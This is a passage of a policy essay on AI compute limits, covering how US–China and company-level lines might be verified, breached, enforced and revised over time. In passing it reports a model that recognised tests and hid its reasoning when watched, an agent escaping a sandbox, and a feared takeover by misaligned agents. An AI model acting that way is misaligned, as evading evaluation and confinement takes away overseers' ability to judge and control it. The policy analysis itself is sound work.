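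The AI secrets most at risk from inspection are methods. Inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would see a rival's code, and anyone who can recognise a better algorithm can also describe it to colleagues at home. The country with the better methods would lose most, and no treaty would work without it.

Inspectors could ask for less. Sealed processors of the kind Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would report little more than how many operations went into a model. This inspection would expose the fewest secrets, but it would not detect that a laboratory had found a way to get ten times as much from each operation, and that kind of progress loosens a compute limit over time.

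### How much would a breach gain?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a breach gave a company or state only a lead of that size, and the lead then faded, it would resemble the Bismarck's extra 6,000 tons, which were useful but did not decide anything.

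A lead of a few months could come to matter more. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was describing an accident, but a government that could direct such agents would have a weapon its rival lacked. The lead might also grow. If AI let one side do research twice as fast as the other, a six-month lead would reach eighteen months within a year, measured at the slower side's pace.

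Followers usually limit such gaps by copying. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. The larger figure starts from computing power. The leading American laboratories have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, and the think tank IFP estimates from past trends that this alone should put them about thirteen months ahead. IFP also estimates that Chinese developers close half of that gap by distilling American models, though the writer concedes that there is little evidence for that share. The writer thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because followers can also buy training material more cheaply a few months late, read about methods that have already worked,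 and steal secrets.

On this account, an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. The writer concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without a Chinese agreement and probably keep a smaller lead. A rough calculation supports this. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.3 months. If American companies cut their research computing to a third, they would lose about five months of their thirteen-month lead. That would be uncomfortable, but they would still lead unless the cut lasted long enough for China to build many more chips.

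Copying is less useful for catching up with a company or state that secretly crosses the line, because outsiders cannot distil a model that its maker keeps hidden. A secret breach could therefore open a wider gap than an openly released model does.

The imbalance in computing also weakens the threat of resumed development that should keep each side from breaking a line. If China broke a ceiling, American companies could resume and soon overtake it, whereas China would resume from far behind if the United States broke one. The threat could therefore deter Beijing more easily than Washington.

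### Does the United States need China's agreement?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

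He and the ChinaTalk writer disagree less than it seems. A lead of half a year can allow a delay of a few months, and nothing in the ChinaTalk estimate suggests it could allow ten years. The dispute is about how long people need to learn to control much more capable systems. Amodei wrote in September that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. If Amodei is right, domestic rules might be most of what is needed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that it may be good to start with them anyway.

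An agreement would also have to offer China something. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Throttling presumably means restricting the trade on which Chinese AI depends, above all in chips.

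On that premise, Beijing would have little reason to accept a cap on each company's share of computing, because it would preserve the American lead. Washington would be reluctant to accept an equal ceiling on training compute. A threat could make an unequal deal more attractive to China by worsening the status quo, but only while China needs what the United States withholds. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy under licence, have dwindled as the country builds its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, so the threat would still have some force for now.

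### How much patience would a line require?

The condition from the repeated race, *d*ᵏ ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*), shows how gain, delay and patience trade off. A round lasts a month, *d* is the weight a party gives a payoff one month away, *G* is the gain from breaching the line alone, *L* is the loss from a race, and *k* is the number of months before the rival notices. The table converts the smallest *d* that meets the condition into the weight the party would have to give a payoff a year away, where 1 means it values the future as much as the present.

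| Monthly gain from a breach, compared with the monthly cost of a race | Rival finds out after one month | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | almost 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten times as large | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| A hundred times as large | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A government that values a payoff a year away at 0.7 of the same payoff now would keep to the line in the top row at any of these delays. In the middle row it would keep to the line only if its rival would find out about a violation within about three months, and in the bottom row only within about ten days. Nobody has measured *G* or *L* for AI, so the table doesn't show which row applies.

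It also assumes that the rival can still race after discovering the breach. If a breach brought a lasting advantage, there would be no punishment, and patience would encourage a breach instead of deterring it, because a government that cared about the distant future would value a permanent lead more highly.

### How companies have treated their own limits

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing this pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Suppose two companies both adopt that rule, and the leader is three months ahead. If the leader judges its next model unsafe, it can pause until the other catches up. After that, the rule doesn't require either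 company to pause, even if both consider the next model dangerous.

OpenAI has paused twice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. It paused again later that month after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

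OpenAI's pause shows that a company that stops alone has to watch its rivals keep launching models. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have trained these models before OpenAI stopped, so the launches do not show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause.

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next main training run from November to January and says it will wait longer if its safety work is unfinished by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

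He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but Lifland's model predicts that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both views could be right, because a product that arrives six weeks late can lose a company customers even if the research behind it hardly slows.

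Anthropic's shares, which had listed on the Nasdaq earlier in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But they had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of how long shareholders would tolerate a real halt.

Amodei believes competition can even spread restraint. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that would hurt a company less than losing good researchers would. He gives no example of a rival that gave up a more capable model for this reason.

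These episodes show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive, but they are poor evidence that rivals would keep to a common limit. Each company chose its own timing and its own conditions for resuming, and OpenAI stopped after incidents that gave it private reasons to stop. No company stopped because it had reached an agreed number, and none promised to stay stopped if others went on. Still, the companies may be willing to accept more together than these pauses suggest. OpenAI complains that restraint puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and a rule that stopped everyone would remove much of that disadvantage.

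### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold would trigger incident reports but would not limit what either side may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

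Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

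"Always a human" is as simple a rule as Schelling's "no gas", but a rival cannot see whether an officer considered a strike before approving it or just pressed a key. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Both sides could then formally keep the rule while people decided very little.

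The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, he had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The public record up to early December shows no agreement between governments on a ceiling for training compute or capability.

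Britain hopes to get further. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact on AI in Manchester in November 2027. He cites a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, which has found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham's principles include independent verification, which a ceiling would need. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes American and Chinese support as necessary. Little may happen when Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami this month. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, the American government resists international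 rules and the British government is likely to begin with private talks.

Congress could regulate American companies sooner. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, after elections in which the Republicans suffered losses and voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and it would not bind China.

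### Companies under one law, states under none

A line has its best chance among American companies. Only a few are at the frontier, a court could enforce a penalty larger than the gain from a breach, and evaluators could check several of them without carrying secrets to a foreign power. Their leaders also say they are afraid. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But the government would need capable inspectors, and AP reports that the American institute best suited to house them receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

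Two governments might also keep a line if each feared its own next model more than the other side's. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests for fourteen years without ratifying it, when neither had much to gain by exceeding it. The same could happen with AI if a few more incidents like the one at Hugging Face persuaded both governments that nobody could use a more capable model safely. Neither would then gain much by crossing the line, so slow detection would matter less.

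Current trends, however, make a line harder to keep. As AI speeds up research, a party that breaks the agreement gains more in less time. As training methods improve, a forbidden run needs fewer chips and is harder for a rival to detect. These changes move the parties down the table and to the right, towards the cells where only an almost perfectly patient government would keep its word, while elections and share prices continue to reward short-term gains. The United States and China also have no inspector whom both trust, and their public talks have not addressed a numerical limit. For these two rivals, the pessimistic argument is more convincing at present.

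### When the ceiling becomes the target

Even if developers kept to an agreed line, it could pull some of them upwards, as the Washington Treaty's limit made 10,000 tons the normal size for a cruiser. The effect would depend on where the parties set the line. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below what the leading companies already use, so it would force them down, and only smaller developers could treat it as a target. But if the parties chose a ceiling of 10^27 because nobody had reached it yet, each company would expect its rivals to go right up to it, and a board that wanted to stop at 10^26 would have to explain why it was giving up capability that the law allowed.

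Officials and customers might also come to treat everything under the line as safe, even though the negotiators did not know where danger began. In November Amodei argued that the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains a model and examines its inner workings. Two companies that each train a model with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP could differ greatly in how carefully they do this and both be within the line.

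If all training runs were the same size, companies could get ahead only through better data, better algorithms and more post-training. They would have a strong reason to move their best researchers into that work, which is the hardest for an inspector to monitor by counting operations.

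## Can a line be moved without losing its hold?

Training keeps getting more efficient, so a limit on training compute protects people less each year unless someone lowers it from time to time. But when people know that a limit can change, they argue over every change, and a rival who expects a higher limit next year has less reason to respect this year's.

Negotiators could let a body revise the agreed limits at its discretion, set a formula for revising them, lift each one once developers meet a condition, or allow changes only by unanimous consent.

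### Leaving the number to a body

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament or the member governments can block an amendment within three months, or six if they ask for more time, but they cannot rewrite it.

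MIRI's draft treaty gives its technical body less freedom, since an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues keep the deciding group small so that it can respond quickly, but each of its two members has a veto. If the head of the technical body concluded that runs of 10^24 FLOP had become dangerous and cut the ceiling to 10^23, either government could undo the cut by withholding its approval for thirty days.

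A body with discretion to move the line has to judge how capable a model trained at the limit could be. Developers know most about this, and those close to a limit usually want it higher. If the line triggers reporting, officials may also want it higher, because they would have fewer companies to supervise.

A movable line protects least when the party it binds can move it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy said AI able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold to be decided later. The February 2026 version dropped the category. As Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A careless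 rival could therefore cause OpenAI to loosen its limits without any negotiation, much as the naval escalator clause let shipbuilders outside the treaty raise everyone's limit.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it. Each company could set stricter rules and later loosen them, but only as far as the minimum. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

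### Dividing by the rate of progress

With a formula, the parties don't need to make a new decision each year. If training becomes *r* times as efficient every year, they can divide the ceiling by *r* each year, so after *t* years it is 10^24/*r*ᵗ. The effective compute of the largest legal run then stays the same.

With the usual estimate of a threefold gain a year, the ceiling would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. The last figure is close to the 10^22 line at which MIRI's inspectors already start work. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on *r*, using the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier. The last column gives how long sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take to reach the ceiling at full speed.

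| Yearly gain assumed | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after three years | Time for sixteen H100s to reach the three-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 10^21 | 17 hours |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

Under the original ceiling the same chips would need two years. To keep cheating as difficult as before, governments would also have to shrink the unmonitored cluster. Its safe size also falls threefold a year, Scher and colleagues note, from sixteen chips to less than one in three years. By then inspectors would need to know about every H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.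 This is one reason they propose a ban on research.

A formula also moves the bargaining to the rate. Setting *r* at 3 instead of 4 would make the ceiling 2.4 times as high after three years, and setting it at 3 instead of 10 would make it 37 times as high. A technical annex on measuring efficiency would matter more than the choice between 10^24 and 10^25 that negotiators had argued over for months. The side with more chips would want a low estimate of *r*, because a high ceiling would let it use them, while a side with fewer chips and good algorithms would lose less from a high estimate.

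Each side would also know more about its own progress than it had to reveal. Under a formula, a company that published a better method would lower the ceiling for everyone, including itself. If it kept the method secret, it could use it under a ceiling that no longer matched its abilities. A ban on research, if it worked, would also stop publication, leaving the people estimating *r* with little to measure.

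An average rate also misses sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A formula based on the average rate would have left the ceiling several times too high until somebody recalculated it.

Negotiators could make the formula easier to agree on by rounding the rate. The ceiling could drop tenfold every two years, from 10^24 to 10^23 to 10^22, which is about 3.2-fold a year and close to the usual estimate. Nobody would need to measure anything, but if progress were actually tenfold a year, the effective compute of the largest legal run would still grow tenfold every two years.

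Anterola and colleagues suggest a different kind of rule for AI that automates AI research. Testers would measure how fast AI is progressing, set a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The rule doesn't require knowing the dangerous level, but it does depend on who chooses the baseline. Suppose a model counts as breaking the trend when progress is twice as fast as the baseline, and testers reset the baseline every year. If progress sped up by a fifth each year, no model would ever break the trend, even though the pace would double in about four years.

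Others want a limit that rises. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can time a complete pause well, because nobody knows when the critical period will come, and that an early pause would stop people from finding out. He prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes. Dean and Larsen's website for their cap on research computing illustrates the same idea with a slider from "Faster" to "Slower". An adjustable rate lets governments react to what they learn, but they could also give way a little at a time, as in Schelling's story of the child and the water, and a rise of 12 percent instead of 10 would get little news coverage.

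### Lifting a limit on a condition

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could pass each limit only after meeting a milestone in monitoring AI. A developer that asked to go further would have to show something new, which Schelling's negotiators could not do when they moved from 50 percent to 49.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the chief scientist's proposal leaves out what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. OpenAI wants limits that rise with human abilities, so someone would also have to measure those abilities.

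Both the limit and the milestone have to be measured, and there has been some progress on measuring the limit. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private text and split words into tokens the same way, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief suggested scoring models per byte of text in future, since laboratories split text differently. Anthropic has not published a score, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when a quiet period after its share listing ends.

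Even a comparable score can fail to trigger a review. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while post-training and reasoning made the models far more capable. If the industry had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023, GPT-5.2 might have stayed above it without anyone asking whether monitoring had kept up.

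The milestone is harder to measure, partly because the model under test can affect the result. Rodriguez says testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. She says they told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to choose an easy test, and a model that recognises the test may help the company pass. A company that is behind has an incentive to insist that the leader has not yet met the condition.

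Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that people will not soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. In that case an honest judge could not lift the first limit. That may be the right outcome, but companies that had accepted a short stop would press for a weaker condition. The pressure could come early, because Mint reports that Pachocki expects AI to help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves.

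Scher and colleagues set stricter conditions for ending their proposed halt. These may include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, established agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A record of several years is difficult to fake quickly. Agreement among experts is easier to dispute, because a government could find a dissenter if it wanted to keep the halt, or choose a favorable panel if it wanted to end it.

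### Changing it only by unanimous consent

If every party has to agree to a change, nobody needs to measure anything until someone asks for one. This rule suits limits whose meaning stays the same, and it helped the 3 percent deficit limit outlast several reforms.

For training compute, the same procedure would favour whoever gained from a loose limit. If training efficiency triples each year, blocking a revision for three years has the same effect as raising the ceiling 27-fold, and the blocking party would never have to defend an increase. It could also demand a concession on trade or chips in return for its consent.

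The parties could reverse this by writing a falling schedule into the treaty and requiring unanimity to halt it. A government that refused to negotiate would then face a tighter limit. Both sides would have to accept the schedule before they knew which of them it would hurt more. A side that later found it unbearable could still leave the treaty.

### What became of the legal thresholds

The Commission has so far left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. It has been more willing to change a number that officials control by themselves. In April 2025 it proposed in draft guidelines that a model should count as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, but the final version that July used 10^23. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, so that threshold rises automatically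 as models grow.

Officials can also make exceptions to the EU threshold without changing it. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. Companies then bargain over individual models instead of the number, so the number stays stable but matters less.

In the United States, a change of president ended the federal thresholds before anyone revised them. President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update its 10^26 reporting threshold regularly, but President Trump revoked the order first. In January 2025 the department also published export controls on the *weights* (trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best openly available one, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American controls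 by openly releasing a strong model. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute line from 2027. Under its successor, SB 53, the legislature makes that decision, and the state's Department of Technology recommends each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Does one exception destroy a line?

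Schelling and Alexander both argued that whoever gives way once will find it hard to stop. But several limits have survived a change. The United States dropped its 20 percent enrichment limit on exported uranium in 1958, and the figure returned as a goal twenty years later. The Washington negotiators made an exception for the battleship Mutsu and kept the rest of the agreement. Climate diplomats added 1.5°C to 2°C without giving up the idea of a temperature limit.

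In the naval and climate cases, something limited further demands. Japan's rivals received battleships in exchange for the Mutsu, and 1.5°C was a stricter limit, so it did not suggest that 2.5°C might be acceptable too. The embryo researchers who dropped their 14-day ban had nothing similar to limit further demands. A handful of cases cannot show how often lines survive being moved, especially since limits that collapsed immediately are less likely to be remembered.

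They do suggest that the slippery slope is a risk, not a certainty, at least for limits whose breach people can survive. The United States was able to restore its uranium limit after two decades of exports. But if rivals raised a compute ceiling and the next model escaped control, they could not restore the old one. If they lowered it too far, they would lose some useful AI and could raise it again the following year. This is a reason to make a ceiling harder to raise than to lower, for example by letting either government lower it alone but requiring both to agree to raise it. Each government would then have to trust the other not to lower the ceiling just to hold back its rival.
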